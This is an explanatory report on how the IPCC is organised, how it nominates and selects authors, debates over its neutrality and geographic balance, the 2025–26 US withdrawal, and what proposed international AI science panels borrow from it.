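# How the IPCC chooses its authors, what critics say, and what AI science panels can learn from it

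## What is the IPCC, and why is it proposed as a model for AI?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the international body that assesses research on climate change for governments. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Every five to eight years it publishes a very long assessment of climate research, with short summaries whose wording the governments agree on. Since 2018, politicians, company heads and researchers have repeatedly proposed an equivalent for artificial intelligence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* reports that both critics and supporters call this panel an "IPCC for AI". The nickname is ambiguous because the IPCC is both an association of governments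 and a network of scientists, and most people who want to copy it mainly want one of the two.

### How the IPCC works

The governments are the "panel" in the name. Their representatives meet in the Plenary, usually twice a year, to decide whether to write a report, what it will cover and who will lead the work. In its governing principles, the IPCC (1998) committed itself to "all best endeavours" to reach consensus, and a government that still disagrees about a report can have its view recorded. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, looked at what a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance could learn from the IPCC. They estimate that roughly 120 governments attend a typical Plenary and around 40 actively shape its decisions, with Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia among the most active.

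At the start of each assessment, governments elect a Bureau of about 40 experts to lead it. Most belong to one of three Working Groups, which cover the physical science of climate (Working Group I), impacts and adaptation (Working Group II), and mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions (Working Group III). Two co-chairs run each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They have a technical support unit of five to ten staff, which coordinates the authors and keeps everyone to the timetable. The government of the developed-country co-chair pays for this unit, which has usually been based at that co-chair's institution. Hughes and colleagues think this arrangement has tended to let that co-chair's outlook and contacts dominate the report. The central secretariat in Geneva has only 15 staff and no direct part in producing the assessments. The IPCC's funding comes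 from its two parent organisations and voluntary contributions from governments. The IPCC says a trust fund helps experts from developing countries take part.

Hundreds of outside scientists write the chapters of IPCC reports, and the IPCC does not pay them. The IPCC (2024) describes their job as assessing published literature, and they do no new research for the reports. They use a fixed vocabulary to state how certain each finding is.

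Every report follows the steps in the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. Nominated experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the Plenary then decides on the outline, timetable and budget. The Working Group's Bureau picks the authors from lists of nominees. The authors write a first draft for outside experts to review, then a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, which experts and governments review at the same time. Review editors on each chapter check that the authors have dealt with all the comments, and the IPCC eventually publishes every comment with its reply. After one more round of government comments, the Plenary approves the summary line by line and accepts the full report without going through its text.

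All of this takes time. The IPCC's *Review and Scoping process of the Working group I contribution* lists 29 April to 23 June 2019 as the dates of the expert review of the first draft of Working Group I's part of the sixth assessment. Review of the second draft began on 2 March 2020, more than eight months after the first review ended.

### Policy-relevant but policy-neutral

The IPCC calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". A report may describe how much the world would warm under high and low emissions, and the effects on coasts, harvests or the cost of energy, but it may not tell a government which of those futures to choose.

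The IPCC's neutrality rule has a scientific origin, but it was also partly a way to keep developing countries involved. During the first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, participants in Working Group III debated policy alternatives. Mahony recounts in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that several developing countries objected because participants from the global North far outnumbered their own, and they did not want a climate policy worked out in such a setting. In 1990 a separate negotiating committee took over the policy work and went on to draft the UN climate convention, while the IPCC kept the scientific work.

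Authors, reviewers and governments have disagreed about where neutrality ends. In the third assessment, published in 2001, Working Group II included a chart known as the "burning embers", whose blurred bands of colour showed when, in the authors' judgement, different kinds of harm would set in as temperatures rose. The authors meant to help policymakers decide for themselves what counted as "dangerous" interference with the climate, the term used in the convention. A reviewer for the US government objected that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the chart too cautious about when the danger would begin. During the fourth assessment, a US reviewer found the successor chapter almost "theological", and a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with the 2 °C limit that politicians were then discussing. At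 the approval session for the fifth, the United Kingdom proposed removing the dotted lines from a new version of the chart so that it would look scientifically neutral.

Mahony concludes that no universally accepted boundary exists, and that authors, reviewers and governments must renegotiate it as science and politics change. Some critics go further and doubt that neutrality is possible. The fifth assessment included scenarios that relied heavily on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. The IPCC didn't tell governments to do this, but the technology later appeared in national policy scenarios as an option under serious consideration. An AI panel that ranked risks by severity, or said how close a dangerous capability was, could expect a similar dispute.

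### How the idea moved from climate to AI

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the IPCC's design to a UN committee on atomic radiation that dates from 1955 and that assesses the evidence but leaves the rules to others. The IPCC added government approval of the summary. Its assessments later supplied the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement, and that success is the main reason people use it as a template. Governments created a comparable body for biodiversity in 2012 and another for chemicals and waste in 2025.

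Canada and France made the first attempt at an IPCC for AI in 2018, when they announced an International Panel on AI. The Canadian Prime Minister's office hoped it would become "a global point of reference" for research results and best practices. Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, reported that the panel was to follow the IPCC's model, that the United States disliked the plan, and that within little more than a year the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. The partnership has carried out research on a range of AI issues, but calls for an IPCC for AI continued and grew louder in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The Peninsula reported that in September of that year Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked for a body similar to the IPCC that would include scientists "but also tech companies and independent experts".

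These proposals have less in common in their design than their shared label suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* distinguishes political legitimacy, which governments grant to institutions that respond to their priorities, from scientific credibility, which depends on rigour and independence from governments. Worldwide membership is distinct from both. A panel can draw experts from every continent without any government being committed to its findings.

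The best-known plan, from October 2023, aimed for scientific credibility. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, wrote the article with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They admired the IPCC for doing no fundamental research of its own and for staying out of policy proposals, and they wanted computer scientists to lead the new panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Their description fits the scientists who write the IPCC's reports but leaves out the governments, which commission the reports, review them and approve the summaries.

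Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a fuller list of design principles. Its seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It proposed a panel that would deal only with safety and security, have no regulatory or policymaking authority, and protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel able to share detailed information. Members would be experts from around the world, to win the trust of governments and industry. The panel would also help to produce measures of AI progress where agreed ones were missing, which goes beyond the IPCC's practice of assessing what others have published.

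The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England followed within days. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced an expert panel to report on the state of AI science, which he said was inspired by the way the IPCC "was set up to reach international science consensus". Twenty-nine countries and the European Union backed the report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that it would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would be chair, and country representatives would form an advisory panel. Governments could therefore comment on the report, but it did not need their approval. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the British government set the procedures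 by itself and gave the chair full editorial control. This process led to the International AI Safety Report.

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to copy the IPCC's involvement of governments, which the 2023 plans had left out. They argued that the UN's strength is bringing governments together, so scientists and policymakers should write its reports jointly, over several years, and cover a broad range of AI's risks and benefits. The bargaining would itself be useful, because the officials who took part would carry the findings into other negotiations. They accepted that such a process would be slow and less independent, so they proposed a second body, led by independent scientists, to report every year only on the risks of advanced AI. They advised against a purely scientist-led process inside the UN, arguing that it might water down the material on risks and still lack the legitimacy that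 government involvement brings.

The UN chose something close to that. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The text, reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, commits them to a scientific panel on AI "with balanced geographic representation". The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica then led the talks on the panel's rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UN General Assembly adopted the rules without a vote on 26 August 2025.

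The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity for three years. Each year they are to produce a "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" summary report, a phrase taken almost word for word from the IPCC. Military AI is outside their remit. Governments keep some control over the panel through the General Assembly, which appoints the members, hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year, and may decide at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, whether the arrangement continues. The panel has a worldwide membership and claims scientific independence, but no plenary of governments agrees the outline of its report or approves the text. IPCC governments commit themselves to the findings through that procedure.

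### The case against having such a body

Some critics reject the idea in any form. Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) attacked the Suleyman and Schmidt plan as part of a self-serving campaign. It argued that people close to the industry talk up a "non-existent apocalypse" to win strict licensing of advanced AI, which would protect the existing tech giants from competition. The suspicion about motives has some basis. Suleyman and Amodei both ran AI companies, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who endorsed an IPCC-like body the same month, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. But the plan gave the panel no power to license anyone, so the argument is much stronger against licensing than against a panel. One purpose of a panel would also be to examine whether the danger is real.

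The US government objects on grounds of sovereignty. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," a US representative named Lovelace said of the UN panel, according to the Inquirer. Lovelace worried that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, and also complained that the choice of members was "nontransparent." The panel can only publish assessments, so governments cede no authority to it. The concern about influence is harder to dismiss, because the panel's supporters hope it will have influence.

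People who liked the idea raised more awkward doubts. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors included Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlined an IPCC-like "Commission on Frontier AI" three months before the Suleyman plan, but questioned whether such a commission would work. Research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse, whereas a recent IPCC report had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers. AI experts nominated by governments would also lack the established discipline that supports climate scientists under political pressure. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but feared that a commission with broad political representation might never reach a real scientific consensus. Looser advisory panels with less political standing might do better. This seems the strongest objection, though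 it counts against a full copy of the IPCC and doesn't rule out something smaller.

According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report. Some industry insiders have predicted human-level AI within three years, so a body with the IPCC's procedures would probably be too slow. The Bletchley report did not need government approval, and an interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024, about six months after Sunak announced the report.

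## How are IPCC authors nominated and chosen?

Choosing the authors is one of the quicker parts of an IPCC assessment. For the seventh assessment report (AR7), now in preparation, the IPCC called for nominations on 7 March 2025, and the Working Groups had settled their author lists by 2 July. In that time, governments and scientific organisations nominated experts, and each Working Group's Bureau chose from the nominees. Governments influence the choice by nominating experts and electing the Bureau, but they do not choose the authors themselves.

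The IPCC (2013) sets out the rules in Appendix A, its procedures for preparing reports. The 2025 call still relied on them. Sections 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 cover the coordinating lead authors, who run a chapter; the lead authors, who write it; and the review editors.

### Who can nominate

Under section 4.3.1, the co-chairs of a Working Group ask for nominations through their Bureau and the IPCC secretariat. Governments, Bureau members and observer organisations (bodies such as universities and scientific societies that the IPCC has admitted to its sessions) can put names forward. The rules expect Bureau members to look for experts in their own regions "where necessary", so that developing countries have appropriate representation. The secretariat keeps the lists of nominees and makes them available to member governments.

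Each government handles its nominations through a focal point, usually an office in a ministry. In its letter to the focal points, the IPCC (2025) asked them to state which chapter and role suited each nominee, and to attach a list of publications and a CV in English of no more than four pages. An expert could be nominated for more than one Working Group. The deadline was 17 April, and the IPCC accepted no late nominations.

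That left six weeks, and applicants had less because focal points needed time to process the forms. The UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025) gave British experts from 11 March to 10 April to apply. In a guide for applicants, the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies and an IPCC observer, listed deadlines of 10 April for Italy and 14 April for Kenya. The IPCC and local institutions ran almost 20 online events, most of them in the first half of April, to attract people who had never applied. According to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025), one of the sessions for East Africa took place on 15 April, the day after Kenya's deadline.

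Focal points differ in how they choose nominees. In the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*, the British focal point promises to nominate every applicant who meets the selection criteria. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, says that focal points usually assess the applications and send the IPCC a subset. Appendix A has no rules for this step. Some focal points nominate no one. When the IPCC surveyed them about its fourth assessment, only half of those from developing countries and economies in transition had submitted nominations, compared with more than 90% of those from developed countries.

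An expert whose government is slow or unfriendly can seek nomination in other ways. The InterAcademy Partnership recommends going through the focal point, but it tells applicants who hear nothing back that they can also approach an observer organisation. Someone from the global South who lives in Europe can contact the focal points of both their home country and the country where they live. A government and an observer organisation can both nominate the same person, and Appendix A gives neither kind of nomination priority.

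### How the Bureaus choose

Section 4.3.2 leaves the selection to the Working Group's Bureau, under the "general guidance and review" of governments. The authors of a chapter or report "shall aim to reflect" four things:

- the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise
- geographical representation, with at least one author and normally two or more from developing countries
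- a mixture of people with and without IPCC experience
- gender balance.

For chapters about a particular region, the IPCC should make every effort to include experts from that region. After choosing the authors, the Bureau reports to the Plenary on how it chose them and how far it met the aims.

The rules set a minimum for developing countries but give no numbers for the other aims, and they don't rank the aims. If the leading specialist on a topic is a European man who has already worked on two reports, the Bureau has to decide which aim to give up. The first aim is the hardest to check. In 2025 the Working Groups gave governments tables of their authors by sex, IPCC experience and whether they came from developing countries. They gave no table of disciplines or schools of thought, although much of the criticism of the IPCC is about these.

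The three working groups selected authors in slightly different ways. In Working Group I, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025), the technical support unit spent a week compiling the nominations and matching each person's expertise to keywords that the Bureau had agreed. Bureau members then picked 15 experts per chapter, and cut this to about nine in a second round. The co-chairs used these choices to propose a team for each chapter. The Bureau settled the coordinating lead authors on 10 June, commented on the rest by email and finished the list at a two-day meeting in Geneva. Two of the people it chose declined, and it agreed on replacements.

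Each member of Working Group II's Bureau named 60 people across the whole report. The co-chairs drafted teams from the combined list, going back to the full set of nominees when an expertise or a region was missing. Other Bureau members pointed out gaps and suggested people to fill them. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) describes how that group's Bureau members ranked the nominees independently before meeting. They judged potential coordinating lead authors partly on their ability to run an international team.

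The support units may have more influence than these accounts suggest. The IPCC tells applicants on its nominations website that Bureau members each mark their first and second preferences, and that the support unit then "builds up a draft author list" for the Bureau to comment on. In the 2025 reports, the co-chairs do most of the drafting. Either way, a few people write the first version and everyone else proposes changes, which probably gives the drafters more say over who is chosen. This is one way a co-chair's outlook and contacts could shape a report, as Hughes and colleagues feared.

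Money also limits the choice. The IPCC expects governments and observer organisations to pay for their nominees' travel, and its trust fund supports only authors from developing countries and economies in transition. For Working Group II, governments approved 130 trips from the fund, and the group's Bureau says it considered geographical balance "while acknowledging the funding limits". The InterAcademy Partnership estimates that a coordinating lead author does two and a half to three months of unpaid work over three years, and authors must also attend four week-long meetings. Experts whose employers will not release them are unlikely to apply.

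### People who join without a nomination

Section 4.3.2 also allows the Bureau to select experts outside the lists who are "known through their publications and works". On paper, a Bureau could use this exception to pass over the nominees and invite whomever it liked, but it seems to have mattered little in AR7. When the IPCC announced the authors in August 2025, it described all of them as nominees of governments and observer organisations, and the Working Groups' reports mention no outside additions. Bureau members have little need of the exception because they can nominate people themselves before the deadline.

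Contributing authors are a much larger group, numbering "many hundreds" according to the IPCC (2024). The lead authors may enlist them to supply specific knowledge, such as a piece of text or a dataset. They need no nomination, and the Bureau does not select them. The UK government tells interested British experts to contact the coordinating lead authors or the support units directly. The four aims apply only to coordinating lead authors and lead authors, so a chapter with a well-balanced team can still get much of its specialist material from the team's own colleagues. The lead authors remain responsible for the text, which limits what a contributor can do alone.

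Chapter scientists, who give the teams technical and logistical help, also join without a nomination. For AR7, the Wellcome Trust is paying for early-career researchers from developing countries to do this job, and more than 1,300 people had applied by October 2025.

A chapter normally has two to four review editors, and under IPCC rules they should normally include a member of the Working Group's Bureau, which selects the authors. Bureau members therefore help judge whether the authors they chose have answered reviewers' comments. Review editors may not be authors or reviewers of the same material, but they may have helped select its authors.

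Governments learn who has been selected fairly late. The three Bureaus presented their lists to the full IPCC Bureau on 2 July 2025, and invitations went out that month. The IPCC (2025) sent governments the names by letter on 15 August. The Working Groups reported on the selection to the Plenary at the end of October, after the authors had started meeting online. Governments could still complain at that point, but the selection could hardly be restarted. The full Bureau is better placed to intervene. During the selection for the fifth assessment (AR5), for example, Working Group I had to reconsider the geographical balance of its list.

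### What the 2010 review changed

Some of these rules date from a crisis that began in late 2009, when someone published emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and their colleagues. The emails strengthened a suspicion that a few long-standing members ran the IPCC and kept critics out. Readers also found mistakes in the fourth assessment, including a wrong claim about how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked for an independent review from the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had set up to advise international bodies.

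The council reported in August 2010. Governments adopted most of its recommendations that October and carried them out over the next two years (IPCC, 2012). They strengthened the procedures for selecting authors, reviewing drafts, using literature that had not been peer-reviewed, and describing uncertainty. They also created an executive committee to run the IPCC between plenaries and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which the IPCC now checks every author before appointment.

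The limit on terms of office may be the change with the clearest effect on author selection. The IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and Working Group co-chairs may now serve only one term in the post, usually the length of one assessment. The co-chairs do much of the work of assembling the author teams, so the limit stops the same pair from doing it twice in a row. The suspicion about insiders also drew more attention to the balance between veterans and newcomers when the Bureaus chose AR5's authors. According to the IPCC, 68% of those authors were new to the organization, but the share fell to 53% in the sixth assessment (AR6), so the effect did not last.

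The reforms changed the nomination process much less. The review had recorded a complaint that some governments nominated the wrong people, either because they did not know who their best scientists were or because they gave politics more weight than qualifications. Governments kept their right to nominate, and each still decides how to use it.

### How many nominees become authors

For AR7, the IPCC appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees (18%). For AR6, it invited 721 from 2,858 (25%). Competition increased mainly because nominations rose by about a third, while the number of places fell by 8%. In a January 2024 fact sheet, the IPCC gives different totals for AR6, with 743 authors and about 2,827 nominations, and explains that author numbers change as people resign or join during an assessment. The rate on those figures is 26%.

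An individual's chance of being chosen was somewhat better than 18%, though it is harder to work out by how much. The three Working Groups' own nomination totals add up to exactly 3,771, and Working Group II reports that many experts were nominated to more than one group. The total must therefore count some people two or three times, so fewer than 3,771 individuals were competing for the 664 places.

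| Working Group | Nominees | Chosen | Share chosen | Newcomers nominated | Newcomers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (physical science) | 1,019 | 193 | 19% | 845 | 118 |
| II (impacts and adaptation) | 1,541 | 249 | 16% | 1,281 | 163 |
| III (cutting emissions) | 1,211 | 222 | 18% | 682 | 133 |

Nominees who had already been an IPCC author or review editor were much more likely to be chosen. In Working Group I, 43% of them got a place, compared with 14% of newcomers. In Working Group II the rates were 33% and 13%. This need not be favouritism, because veterans tend to be more senior and Working Group II deliberately looked for review editors who had held senior roles in earlier assessments. Newcomers still fill most of the places, but people who never get a first nomination also miss the advantage that experience brings in later rounds. Working Group III's figures show no such gap,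 probably because it defined newcomers differently. Its 56% share of newcomers is close to the 60% of Working Group II's nominees who reported no IPCC experience, even as a reviewer.

The IPCC publishes the name, citizenship, country and institution of everyone it appoints. It shares the lists of nominees with governments but gives the public only statistics about them, such as the totals above. Researchers therefore cannot compare the publications, disciplines or views of the nominees a Bureau accepted with those of the nominees it rejected. The earlier step, in which focal points decide whom to nominate, is even harder to study because the people they turn down may never appear in the IPCC's records. If a government regularly held back scientists whose work it disliked, the published figures would show only a shorter list from that country, which could equally mean that few people had applied.

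This makes it hard to tell where an imbalance among the authors comes from. All three Bureaus chose a higher share of women for AR7 than there was among the nominees, so selection can partly correct a lopsided pool. The published totals don't show whether the Bureaus also corrected the imbalance between disciplines or made it worse.

### What happened when the United States stopped nominating

Until 2025, the US State Department nominated American experts and supported their travel. In February 2025, the Trump administration kept US officials from attending the IPCC plenary in Hangzhou, China, the first the United States had missed since 1988. The IPCC sent out its call for AR7 authors one week after the meeting ended.

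Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that universities had formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC soon after the decision on Hangzhou. Its ten founding members, among them Princeton, Yale and the small College of the Atlantic, could nominate because they were all IPCC observers already. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, hosts the alliance. On 20 March, four weeks before the deadline, AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) announced a website where researchers could put themselves forward. At the time, Eos, AGU's magazine, described the effort as a supplement to the government's nominations. The State Department then cancelled its own process, and the alliance became the main route for US nominations. It submitted 284 nominations, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for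 Experts*, though a statement on the same page gives 282.

On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* points out that the IPCC is not a treaty and has no formal procedure for leaving. A government leaves by ceasing to attend, nominate and pay, and the US government had stopped doing all three in 2025. The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and remains open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". Authors the IPCC had already appointed kept their places.

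The sources disagree about how many American authors AR7 has and whether the number fell, mostly because their figures cover different things. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* reported a drop from 210 in the AR5 cycle to 46 now. It also cites Pamela McElwee, the Rutgers professor who chairs the alliance, as saying that the total number of US scientists was as high as in the previous cycle. McSweeney (2018) counted 74 for AR6 in *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*.

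| US count | Who it includes | Which reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | US scientists in the IPCC's records | AR5 cycle | Inside Climate News |
| 74 | Authors listed by nationality in 2018 | Three main AR6 reports | McSweeney |
| 55 | Authors at US institutions | Three main AR7 reports | Tandon |
| 46 | "American researchers" | Three main AR7 reports | Inside Climate News |
| More than 70 | US citizens and US-based experts, including committee members | All current IPCC work | AGU |

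The 46 is probably a count by citizenship. Inside Climate News says that the United States still has more authors than any other country, whereas Tandon, who counts by institution, puts the United Kingdom first with 59. Both can be right, because 28 of those 59 are citizens of other countries. If the 46 does count citizens, it should be compared with the 74, and the number of American authors fell by 38% between AR6 and AR7. Tandon compares 74 with 55, which mixes nationality with place of work but still gives a fall of about a quarter.

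The other two figures are consistent with this. The count for the whole AR5 cycle may include special reports as well as the three main reports, so the drop from 210 is probably exaggerated. AGU's total of more than 70 includes committee members and authors working on other reports, such as the special report on cities, for which Carbon Brief counted six authors at US institutions.

McElwee's statement may have meant that as many Americans were nominated as before. Elsewhere in the article, she discusses the drop in US authors and says it doesn't worry her, since it has "made space for other folks". The alliance's 284 nominations make this reading plausible, but checking it would require the number of US nominees for AR6, which the IPCC's published totals don't include.

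The government's absence explains only part of the fall, as McElwee also argues. AR7 has fewer places than AR6, and the Bureaus were trying to appoint more people from developing countries. There is no sign that the Bureaus held the government's conduct against American nominees. Even if every author at a US institution had come through the alliance, 19% of its nominees would have been chosen, close to the 18% for all nominees.

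The loss is clearest among scientists who work for the federal government. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, had eight AR6 authors. Tandon found one in AR7, listed with a note that the scientist would retire on 30 April 2025. Tandon also cites a report that the Trump administration had ordered the agency's scientists to stop their IPCC work. A federal scientist nominated by a university still needs the government's permission to take part.

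The US withdrawal may hurt authors from poorer countries more than American authors. Foundations are paying for US authors' travel. But the United States had provided around 30% of voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief, and it paid nothing in 2025. That August, the IPCC warned governments that it could not guarantee continued travel support for authors from developing countries. In October 2026, its chair suspended a plenary in Addis Ababa after governments failed to agree on the 2027 budget.

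## Do scientists from rich countries dominate the IPCC?

Nearly nine in ten of the people who wrote the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, worked in rich countries. In AR7, half the authors are citizens of the global South, a loose term for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. By head count, rich countries no longer dominate. But critics say that many authors from poorer countries trained at American or British universities, and that they often have less say in a chapter team than their colleagues. The head counts are fairly reliable, but the evidence on training comes mainly from one AR5 report, and the evidence on influence within teams consists of surveys and personal accounts.

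The balance matters for trust as well as for the science. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, argued that developing countries would not trust an assessment in which their own scientists played no part, according to *Back to basics for the IPCC* by Slade, Pathak and colleagues, who all worked in technical support units during AR6. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired Working Group I in the same cycle, said in an interview for Tandon's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (2023) that a mixed team produces a sharper assessment, even in physics, because its members know the research from more regions and are less prone to groupthink.

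### Where the authors work

The first assessment had about 100 authors from around 20 countries. Tandon found that 11% of them worked in the global South and that eight were women, none of them in Working Group I. By AR6, authors came from 87 countries, 38% worked in the global South and about a third were women. The geographic shift came largely from a fall in the US share, from almost 30% of authors in 1990 to about 10% in AR6. The IPCC kept no proper records of its authors for the first three assessments, so the early figures may be slightly wrong, but hardly by enough to explain such a large change.

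The trend has continued in AR7, though the sources define their categories differently.

| Group | 1990 | AR6 | AR7 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the global South, Japan included | 11% | 38% | – | Tandon, 2023 count |
| Work in the global South, Japan excluded | – | – | 42% | Tandon, 2025 count |
| Citizens of the global South | – | – | 50% | Tandon, 2025 count |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | – | 44% | 51% | IPCC |
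| Women | 8% | 33% | 46% | Tandon for 1990, IPCC for AR6 and AR7 |

Only four countries have supplied more authors than Japan over the IPCC's history, so the real rise between AR6 and AR7 is probably larger than the change from 38% to 42%. The IPCC's own category includes "economies in transition" (former communist countries such as Ukraine), most of which Tandon counts as northern. The IPCC seems to classify authors by citizenship, since its 51% is so close to Tandon's 50%.

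About 50 more AR7 authors are citizens of countries in the South than work there. This difference between citizenship and workplace probably also explains why the IPCC announced authors from 111 countries while Tandon found 90. If so, at least 21 countries have a citizen among the authors but no author working there. According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), 15.7% of AR7's authors, or about 104 people, come from Africa, but Tandon counted only about 70 at African institutions.

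The Bureaus have no agreed way to classify people who move between countries. Slade and colleagues ask whether someone born in the South who has worked in the North for many years still represents their country of birth. Yamina Saheb, an author of AR6's report on cutting emissions, lives in Paris and has French and Algerian citizenship. Saheb told Tandon that the French focal point had warned of "extremely tough" competition and suggested going through Algeria instead. The Algerian focal point nominated Saheb, with French support, and Saheb was selected.

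The broad categories also hide large differences between southern countries. Standring, in *Participant Diversity*, puts three quarters of the world's people in the global South, but found that only 14% of AR6 authors came from low- or lower-middle-income countries. Saudi Arabia, which has a higher income, has 13 AR7 authors at its institutions, including an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five AR7 authors are Saudi citizens. Australia has 34 authors, while China, with about fifty times as many people, has 29.

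Women's share of IPCC authors has grown faster than that of scientists from the global South. Women make up 43% of AR7 authors in Working Group I, 52% in Working Group II and 42% in Working Group III, and Carbon Brief counted 51 women and 46 men on the special report on cities. The size of the latest increase is slightly uncertain, because the IPCC said in March 2026 that AR6 had been 44% female, not 33%. That looks like a mistake, because the IPCC's August 2025 announcement gave 44% as the share of AR6 authors from developing countries and economies in transition. In most reports since the fourth assessment, women made up a smaller share of coordinating lead authors, who are more senior, than of lead authors.

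### Where the authors trained

In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), Corbera and three co-authors used CVs to trace the careers of the people who wrote AR5's report on cutting emissions. Corbera and one co-author, Matthew Paterson, had worked on that report. The report's writers represented a fairly wide range of countries, but universities in the United States and the United Kingdom were the main places they had trained, including for many who represented other countries.

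The researchers treated these careers as a network of countries. One way to find the centre of such a network is to measure each country's betweenness, which is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. A country's score is the fraction of the shortest paths between each pair of other countries that run through it, added up over all the pairs. Suppose all the Kenyan and Brazilian authors had studied in Britain and nowhere else abroad. The only path from Kenya to Brazil would run through Britain, so Britain would score highly, while Kenya and Brazil would score zero.

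A country could supply many authors and still be at the edge of such a network if those authors had few ties to their colleagues. They might also have trained at home, in which case American and British universities would have influenced them least, and they might be the most likely to see the subject differently. A country's position in the network doesn't show how much its authors influenced the text.

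The CVs also showed a shared professional background. Only 7% of the authors worked for an international organisation at the time, but the World Bank and the UN Environment Programme were among the ten institutions that the most authors had passed through. Of the 20 authors who published most with one another, 85% had already worked on at least one assessment and half on three or more. The best-connected institutions in this core group included Stanford University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, both in the United States.

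Standring concludes from this research that authors who count as southern are often products of northern networks, which limits "true representation". That seems partly right. José Marengo, who has worked on eight IPCC reports, was born in Peru, took a doctorate in the United States and has spent much of his career in Brazil, where he headed research at the national centre for monitoring natural disasters. An American degree would hardly stop someone like him from knowing South American floods and droughts. Shared training probably matters more in Working Group III, where authors must judge what counts as a fair or affordable way to cut emissions, and people from the same few departments may share assumptions without noticing. Corbera wrote that the analysis was not meant to challenge the validity of the report's messages.

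### How much say authors have in a chapter

In 2018 the IPCC created a task group on gender, which surveyed 1,520 contributors and received 533 replies, only 9% of them from Africa. Only 65% of respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully, and 76% agreed that people with weak English were treated with respect. The most common barrier was lack of time, which 55% named. About a third named childcare, and nearly as many said they lacked the confidence to challenge others, had trouble getting computers or research materials, or received too little money from their home country.

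The IPCC holds its meetings in English, which may be the third or fourth language of an author from the South. Masson-Delmotte told Tandon that people from Europe and the United States tend to speak up and disagree openly in early meetings, while some colleagues, particularly from Asia, think this rude and wait to be invited to speak. Masson-Delmotte hired a company to train Working Group I's authors in running inclusive meetings.

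Language also affects which research the authors assess. For the *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey*, Connors, Pirani and colleagues (2023) questioned the group's 234 authors and review editors, and 152 replied. Only 20% said their chapter had assessed literature in languages other than English, and they more often worked on regional chapters. Saheb said that authors may use work in any UN language, but that in practice "everything is in English".

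For Saheb, the biggest barrier was the price of journals. An author whose university cannot afford subscriptions struggles to do the job. During AR6 the IPCC offered southern authors access through the library of the UN Environment Programme, an arrangement that Slade and colleagues call "ineffective". Authors could not search the literature themselves but had to send requests to librarians and wait, and the library lacked many of the papers they needed. Some relied on northern co-authors to send them papers, which gave those co-authors some control over what their colleagues read, even if they were only trying to help.

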